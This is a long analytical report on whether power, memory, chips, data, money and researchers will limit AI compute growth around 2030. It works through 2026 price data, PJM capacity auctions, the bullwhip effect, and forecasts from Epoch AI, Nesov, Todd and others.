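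Rents had not clearly eased by late 2026. The $2.74 recorded in October came from an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price that week was $3.53. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

### How contracts distorted memory prices

TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) found that a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue in early 2026 than a wafer of ordinary server memory, even though HBM was so scarce. Suppliers had agreed HBM prices for the whole year before ordinary memory became so expensive. Some early contracts for 2026 set HBM prices below 2025 levels, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

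The annual price therefore hid the shortage and probably made it worse, since a manufacturer could earn more by using its wafers for other products. In June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecast that HBM contract prices would rise in 2027 to several times their 2026 level.

Even at 2027 prices, a wafer of HBM might bring in less than a wafer of ordinary memory. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. In late November 2026, an ordinary 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, or $3.77 per gigabit. HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so a wafer of HBM4 would bring in about a fifth to a half as much as a wafer of DDR5 at that price. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because manufacturers sell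 most ordinary memory under contract, and spot prices can be much higher than contract prices during a shortage.

Contracts also slowed the rise in ordinary memory prices. According to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), several US cloud companies had signed agreements limiting how much suppliers could charge them. Customers without such agreements had no such limit. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters.

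Total production probably did not fall that much. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) reports that DRAM revenue grew 24.5 percent in the third quarter. If prices rose by the forecast 13 to 18 percent, manufacturers also sold roughly 6 to 10 percent more, assuming the product mix did not change. The sources may have been describing the supply left for buyers outside the long-term agreements. Either way, slower price growth in late 2026 did not mean that memory was easier to get.

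High memory prices also use up money that could buy other inputs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when their total capex grows by half. If 2026 capex is 100, memory takes 47, leaving 53 for everything else. In 2027, memory would take 102 out of 150, leaving 48. Spending on processors, buildings, power equipment and other non-memory inputs would fall by about 9 percent even as total capex rose.

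That is hard to reconcile with TSMC's expectation of tighter chip supply in 2027. TrendForce also lowered its forecast for memory revenue in November. But a less extreme version is plausible and would resemble the later *Limits to Growth* scenario in which the cost of overcoming shortages takes the capital needed for growth.

### The cap on PJM's power price

PJM's capacity price looks stable only because regulators limit it. The last three auctions all ended at the cap. PJM also estimated what the price would have been without one:

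| Year of delivery | Actual price | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

In the July 2026 auction, the official price fell by 2.5 percent, while the estimated price without the cap rose by almost 5 percent. The auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard (PJM 2026). The previous auction had left it about 6,500 megawatts short, the first time it had missed the standard across its whole territory.

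Removing the cap would have bought very little extra power in that auction. In PJM's simulation, raising the price by 71 percent added $13.3 billion to the total cost but only 77 megawatts of supply, an increase of 0.06 percent. The simulation reuses the offers that suppliers made under the cap, so it cannot show how many new plants a higher price would attract over several years. The auction also took place about 23 months before the power was due, instead of the usual three years or more, and that left too little time to build most types of power plant.

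In July 2025, PJM (2025) said that supply was responding to higher prices. In the auction a year later, new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 megawatts, down from 774 in the previous auction. This is the clearest case so far of a high price failing to bring much new supply, although it will take a few more years to tell whether the response has failed or is just slow.

AI is only part of the reason for the high price. Starting with the 2025/26 auction, PJM changed how it counts each plant's reliable capacity, which reduced measured supply just as the price jumped from $29 to $270. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove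 $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

A higher capacity price would hardly discourage AI companies, because at $325 per megawatt-day, capacity costs only about 1.5 cents an hour for each H100. The increase would affect other electricity customers much more.

PJM had planned to buy extra supply in the autumn, outside its regular auctions. It postponed the purchase after federal regulators approved only part of the plan, mainly because of a dispute over who should pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

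### How shortages exaggerate orders

High prices and full order books can make lasting demand look higher than it is. When customers fear a shortage, they order extra stock, and suppliers further up the chain see orders rise much more than demand originally did. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a cloud company, its supplier and the supplier's own supplier each keep one month's worth of parts in stock and have been ordering 100 parts a month. The cloud company then starts using 120 a month and keeps doing so. Each company orders enough to replace what it has used or shipped, and adjusts its stock to the new monthly rate.

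| | Before | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts used by the cloud company | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Cloud company's orders | 100 | 140 | 120 |
| Supplier's orders | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Orders from the supplier's supplier | 100 | 260 | 20 |

A 20 percent increase in use becomes a 160 percent increase in orders at the far end of the supply chain. Those orders then collapse, even though use never falls. Real companies adjust their stocks more gradually, but their orders still swing more than use does.

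The AI supply chain showed some of this behaviour in 2026. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early to avoid further price increases, which tightened supply and raised prices again. Customers renting chips on demand kept them because they doubted they could get them back. By November, Chinese cloud companies were cutting their 2027 orders, partly because they already had large stocks.

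The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Bullwhip*, uses the bullwhip effect to explain why shortages moved from AI chips in 2023 to memory and flash storage in 2024–25, ordinary server processors in late 2025 and hard disks in 2026. His figures support the effect better than they support this order. Contract prices for ordinary memory were still falling in early 2025, and shortages of memory, server processors and hard disks overlapped in the first half of 2026. In that period, Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60 percent in a quarter, Intel's average server processor cost 27 percent more than a year earlier, and the two main hard-disk makers had sold their whole year's production of high-capacity drives.

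Substitution can pass a shortage from one input to another, as it did with hard disks. Cloud companies that found flash too expensive at $150 per terabyte stored more data on disks, and the disks sold out. Tunguz also claims that every wave of shortages leaves costs permanently higher, but H100 rents fell for almost three years after the first wave. He warns that factories for transformers, flash and turbines will open in 2027 and 2028, when demand may no longer justify them. That would produce a glut, the opposite of several inputs reaching their limits together.

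### Which prices were easing

Flash storage was the first of these markets where prices fell. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the price of the flash used in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months, after customers switched to other types. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to slip in early 2027 and to fall for every type from the second quarter, as production grows by 25 to 30 percent over the year.

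Part of that fall is less reassuring because it came from a shortage of AI processors. 권 reports that Chinese cloud companies ordered less flash partly because they could not get enough processors. A data centre without processors has little use for extra storage, so the shortage lowered the price of a complement.

The price of ordinary memory was still rising, but more slowly. It had reached a record for the tenth month in a row and more than doubled since the end of 2025, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026). Some Chinese companies were postponing purchases, and spot prices had slipped by about 1 percent. North American buyers quickly took the server memory that Chinese companies had given up. TrendForce expects price increases to shrink to 0–5 percent a quarter by late 2027. On that forecast, memory would still cost 8 to 31 percent more at the end of 2027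 than at the start.

One surge in demand can raise every price at once, so the high prices of 2026 do not prove that reserves were running down together. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter, just as chip rents and memory prices were climbing fastest. After such a surge, prices should ease first where supply can expand quickly and last where new capacity takes years. Flash prices falling in 2027, ordinary memory prices levelling off later that year and the PJM power grid remaining short of capacity into 2029 would fit that order. If reserves were running down together, memory prices and chip rents should keep rising even as new factories open. Few of those factories had opened by December 2026, so it was too early to tell from prices whether supply was slow to respond or the shortage would last.

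## Forecasts that the limits will arrive together

Prices up to late 2026 do not show whether several inputs will stay short at the same time. To address this question, forecasters have estimated how far each input can grow, and many of their forecasts put a slowdown around 2030.

### Four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which estimates the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took.

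| Possible limit | Largest run in 2030, in operations (80 percent range) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2–45 GW for one developer, spread over many sites |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Text, images and video worth 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Runs of up to nine months |

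The power estimate starts from 40 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity, which would reach about 90 gigawatts in 2030 at 15 percent growth a year. Epoch AI expected ordinary computing to need 60 gigawatts of that, leaving 30 for AI. It assumed that the leading developer would have a third of AI's capacity and use 80 percent of that for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts. Because AI gets only what is left over, the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 20 percent growth, AI's capacity would double.

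Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. For data, it calculated that the 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web would support a training run of about 8 × 10^28 operations, and that images and video could raise this tenfold. It left out text written by models.

Latency sets a minimum length for a run. A model learns from one batch of data at a time, and each batch has to pass forwards and backwards through every layer of the model before the next can start. The minimum time is

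T = t · L · D/B

where t is the delay per layer, L the number of layers, D the number of tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would train a model with about 416 layers on 820 trillion tokens. With 60 million tokens in a batch and a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, it would take at least 26 days. Latency is therefore a distant limit.

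Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was probably feasible. It expected power to limit growth first and chips second, though it thought power would be easier to expand.

### Shared causes

Epoch AI's simulation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, because heavy investment in one would probably come with heavy investment in the other.

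A shared cause makes it more likely that all inputs fall short together, but also more likely that all of them suffice. Suppose power and chips each have an even chance of falling short of some target. If they are independent, both fall short in 25 percent of cases, both suffice in 25 percent, and only one falls short in the remaining half. At a correlation of 0.5, both fall short in about a third of cases and both suffice in another third.

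Another correlation in the simulation seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasons that developers short of power would train for longer, but the simulation pairs slow growth in power with short training runs. This probably makes its range for the power ceiling too wide.

The simulation also does not link data to the other inputs, although Epoch AI estimated that replacing natural data with good synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed for a training run.

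The largest omission is whether developers would be willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI asked only what they could build if they were.

A year later, Epoch AI gave money a larger role in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The report forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10^29 operations, half the earlier figure, on a cluster costing roughly $200 billion. It calls investment a key uncertainty, "interacting with all the other potential bottlenecks". It also expects the run to need about 10 gigawatts, while the earlier study estimated 6 gigawatts for a run twice as large. One reason may be that training runs seemed to have settled at about two months instead of getting longer, and a shorter run needs more power at once for the same amount of computation.

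### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so the inputs are a better test.

| Quantity | Forecast in 2024 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| US power capacity for AI | 30 GW in 2030 | About 21 GW at the end of 2025, with some 20 GW of new data centres expected in 2026 |
| CoWoS packaging at the end of 2026 | About 87,000 wafers a month, at TSMC's planned growth of 60 percent a year | 120,000–140,000 expected |
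| AI's share of the most advanced wafers | About 20 percent | Just under 60 percent of N3 in 2026 |
| Share of all AI compute that the largest run can use | 26 percent | About 2.5 percent in 2025 |

The first three rows show that supply to AI grew faster than Epoch AI had assumed. If at least half of the new US data-centre capacity in 2026 serves AI, the country will pass the 2030 figure about four years early. The extra packaging came from new capacity, but some of the extra wafers would otherwise have gone into phones and computers. Epoch AI had considered such a shift plausible but left it out of its main forecast, so part of its error came from underestimating how fast AI would use up this reserve of existing supply.

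The last row supports the opposite conclusion. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months. Chip makers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips is doubling every nine months. If the total grows at the same rate, a developer using 26 percent of it could start such a run in early 2027, while one using 2.5 percent would have to wait until late 2029.

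Judged on chips alone, the 2030 forecast therefore still looks achievable even if no developer takes a larger share. But it requires three more years of growth at the present rate, which the supply of N3 wafers and lithography tools may not allow.

### Nesov's date for the end of funding growth

Vladimir Nesov's argument in *Slowdown After 2028* rests on the cost of a training system, the set of chips that trains one model.

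| Year | Training system | Cost | Size of run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | If the trend continues | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | If the trend continues | $770 billion | – |

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute every year, and the rest of the growth came from higher spending. Nesov considered spending $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion impossible unless AI became a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one from 2022 to 2028, would then take until about 2050.

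This would be a severe slowdown but not a halt, and readers of the essay argued that the forecast was too pessimistic. One expected chip production to keep growing by 30 percent a year and chips to improve by 20 percent a year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Chip designers' profit margins could also shrink if demand grew more slowly, but Nesov replied that removing those margins entirely would save less than three years and could happen only once.

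Nesov's figure for what investors would tolerate now looks too low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and forecast data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at about $50 billion each, the equipment would cost about $600 billion. OpenAI would use it for research and customers as well as training, and would rent much of it. Still, OpenAI alone expects to have nearly as much equipment in 2027 as there would be in the 2030 system that Nesov considered impossible.

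This does not refute his argument, because he made an exception for commercial success, and AI revenue has grown extremely fast. It is unclear whether revenue can keep growing that fast.

### Longer waits for larger projects

Even willing investors may have to wait longer as projects get bigger. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made this argument in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), using these estimates for a single developer:

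| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have an existing chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

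Each tenfold increase in scale thus adds about a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the lead time grows by less than two years. The delay reaches five years only if the waits for successive expansions add up. Edelman and Ho expect this because investors who are uncertain about the returns will pay for one expansion and see how it performs before paying for the next. A developer that orders the next data centre before the last one opens avoids most of the extra delay.

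By June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. OpenAI's $600 billion of equipment in 2027 would be more than six times what even the 2.2-fold trend implies for that date. Part of this gap comes from a low starting point. At the prices Nesov gives, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have cost about $37–77 billion.

Lead times can also be shorter than those in the table. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Edelman and Ho accept that the effect may be smaller than their main estimate, and that a developer can keep its training runs growing for a year or two by giving them a larger share of its compute.

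Chip factories still have long lead times, and nobody can yet build one in 122 days. Ordering early also means committing money before anyone knows whether the last expansion paid off. Early orders avoid a gradual slowdown but raise the risk of a sudden one.

### Money, power, chips and researchers around 2030

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, makes the broadest case for a joint slowdown. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits his March 2025 argument that the main drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028. He also expected then that growth in compute would slow at some point between 2028 and 2032.

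Todd thought companies could afford training runs of about $10 billion, but that the next tenfold increase in scale would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and the one after that trillions. He expected AI chips to use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would need over 40 percent. He thought TSMC could easily make five times as many AI chips by taking capacity from phones, but that making fifty times as many would be very hard. He also argued that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so developers need ever more researchers. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and he thought the supply of talented people would run out if such growth continued.

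Demand for power and chips is arriving sooner than estimated. The United States had 21 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025, which would use 4.4 percent of the country's average 2023 generation if it ran constantly. If compute grows 2.5-fold and chips become 33 to 52 percent more efficient each year, power use grows 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about four or five years, which still puts it in 2029 or 2030. TSMC's spare capacity is disappearing sooner than Todd expected, since AI may take most N3 wafers by the end of 2027.

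### Whether one limit postpones the others

Forecasts of a joint slowdown usually estimate each limit separately, assuming that demand for an input keeps growing until it reaches that limit. But demand for every input depends on spending, so reaching one limit delays the others.

If Nesov is right and spending stops growing in 2029, compute would then grow 1.4-fold a year. The amount of text needed to train efficiently grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow by only 18 percent a year and double in about four years instead of one. Each year's new chips would use about as much power as the previous year's, because performance per watt improves about as fast as performance per dollar. Utilities and turbine makers would have time to catch up.

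| Limit | Forecast date | Cause other than spending | What happens if spending slows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Around 2030 (Todd) | Slow grid construction, too few turbines and electricians | Annual additions level off |
| Chips | 2028–29 (Patel) | ASML can build only so many EUV tools | Factories catch up with demand |
| Human text | 2026–32 (Villalobos and colleagues) | People write slowly | The date moves back by years |
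| Researchers | Early 2030s (Todd) | A limited number of talented people | Developers hire more slowly |
| Length of training runs | Around 2029 (Epoch AI) | Long runs produce outdated models | Longer runs become more worthwhile |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which found that runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by about 2029, with a 90 percent range from 2026 to 2036. Few developers would train for longer than that, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish first. This limit has its own cause. *AI in 2030* suggests that runs may already have stopped getting longer, which would remove this source of growth without any shortage.

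The limits on text and EUV tools have the clearest separate causes. The argument about lead times is mostly about investors' caution, so it and Nesov's funding limit are not two separate pieces of evidence.

Dylan Patel describes one bottleneck following another, with EUV tools as the last. His account fits this reasoning better than a forecast that the limits will halt growth together. The shortages of 2026 overlapped more than a simple sequence would suggest, but data centre operators still worked around a slow grid while memory was sold out. Some overlap is normal because a company that plans well tries to reach several limits at once.

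The dates are also close together because compute grows so fast. In the 2024 study's middle estimate, chip supply would allow a training run 4.5 times as large as the largest run feasible under all the limits combined. Compute that grows fourfold a year covers that difference in 13 months.

A sudden loss of funding is the only cause that could slow every input in the same month, and even then the effect on total compute may be moderate. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a contribution to an online discussion, informally estimates that models in 2031 could have 200 to 400 times the compute of models in use when it was written, and that a bursting bubble might reduce this by a factor of three. If compute grows threefold a year, that is a delay of about one year. A crisis that led chip makers to cancel factories could do more damage.

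### Whether AI can pay its way past the limits

Forecasters who disagree expect AI revenue to grow fast enough to pay for each expansion. *AI in 2030* projected that developers' revenue would keep tripling and reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $105 billion in August 2026.

To fund Nesov's $770 billion system with half of one year's revenue, a developer would need revenue of about $1.5 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged a little over $50 billion a year each in August 2026, so one of them would have to grow 2.3-fold a year for four years. Their revenue grew much faster than that in 2026, but from a base roughly thirty times smaller than the target. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Revenue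 can miss a projection and still grow fast, but lenders rely on such projections when they finance data centres.

Revenue helps least where the obstacle is time, as with EUV tools.

Others expect AI's own research to lift the limits. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), AI will likely automate much of AI research once it can complete tasks that take people tens of hours. This could reduce the compute needed for a given result, but it would do much less to increase the supply of compute, since factories and power lines also need machines, permits and workers. Edelman and Ho mention that robots and better project designs could speed up construction, but call this very speculative.

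Even in software, faster work at one stage can move the bottleneck to another. AI Forecast Ledger cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

### The record of pessimistic forecasts

Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough to raise doubts about predictions of a slowdown. In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it less, and Todd found that his own forecasts had also been too cautious. Company leaders were the only group that had been mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

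Other comparisons are more mixed. In a survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the best result at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters underestimated the results by 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. They also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

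All three comparisons mainly concern what AI can do. A forecaster can be wrong about a mathematics test and right about the number of lithography tools, so Todd's results are only weak evidence against physical limits. The record on physical inputs is more relevant, and it also favours the optimists. Epoch AI's 2024 forecasts for power and packaging were too low, and Patel's forecast for ASML was out of date within months. But most of these errors concern supply that companies could expand within two years, so they are weak evidence about 2029, when growth will depend on factories that companies must order in 2026 or 2027.

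### How slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI ability. They measured ability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At a 50 percent success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

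In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E. After a short adjustment, growth rates follow

g_Y = γ(g_C + (λ/β)·g_E)

where g_Y, g_C and g_E are the growth rates of the time horizon, training compute and experimental compute. The constant γ measures how strongly ability responds to more training compute, and λ/β how strongly algorithms respond to more experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to it. Slower compute growth therefore does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

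OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models have grown at nearly the same rate, so the horizon doubles roughly each time compute does. Applying that rule to different growth rates gives:

| Annual growth of research compute | Time for the horizon to double | Time to go from 10 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 3 years |
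| 2 times | 12 months | 4 years |
| 1.4 times (Nesov's slowdown) | 25 months | 8 years |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they project that AI will complete one-month tasks at a 50 percent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

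The evidence for a constant γ is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling is real, models would become able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

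The main objection to the model is that it leaves out researchers. Adding human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Automated researchers could change it much more, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot accelerate its own software development without more compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that limits on compute would slow progress only "somewhat", because developers would invest more in algorithms.

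A slowdown in compute growth would probably not affect AI progress noticeably right away. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the chips they already had.
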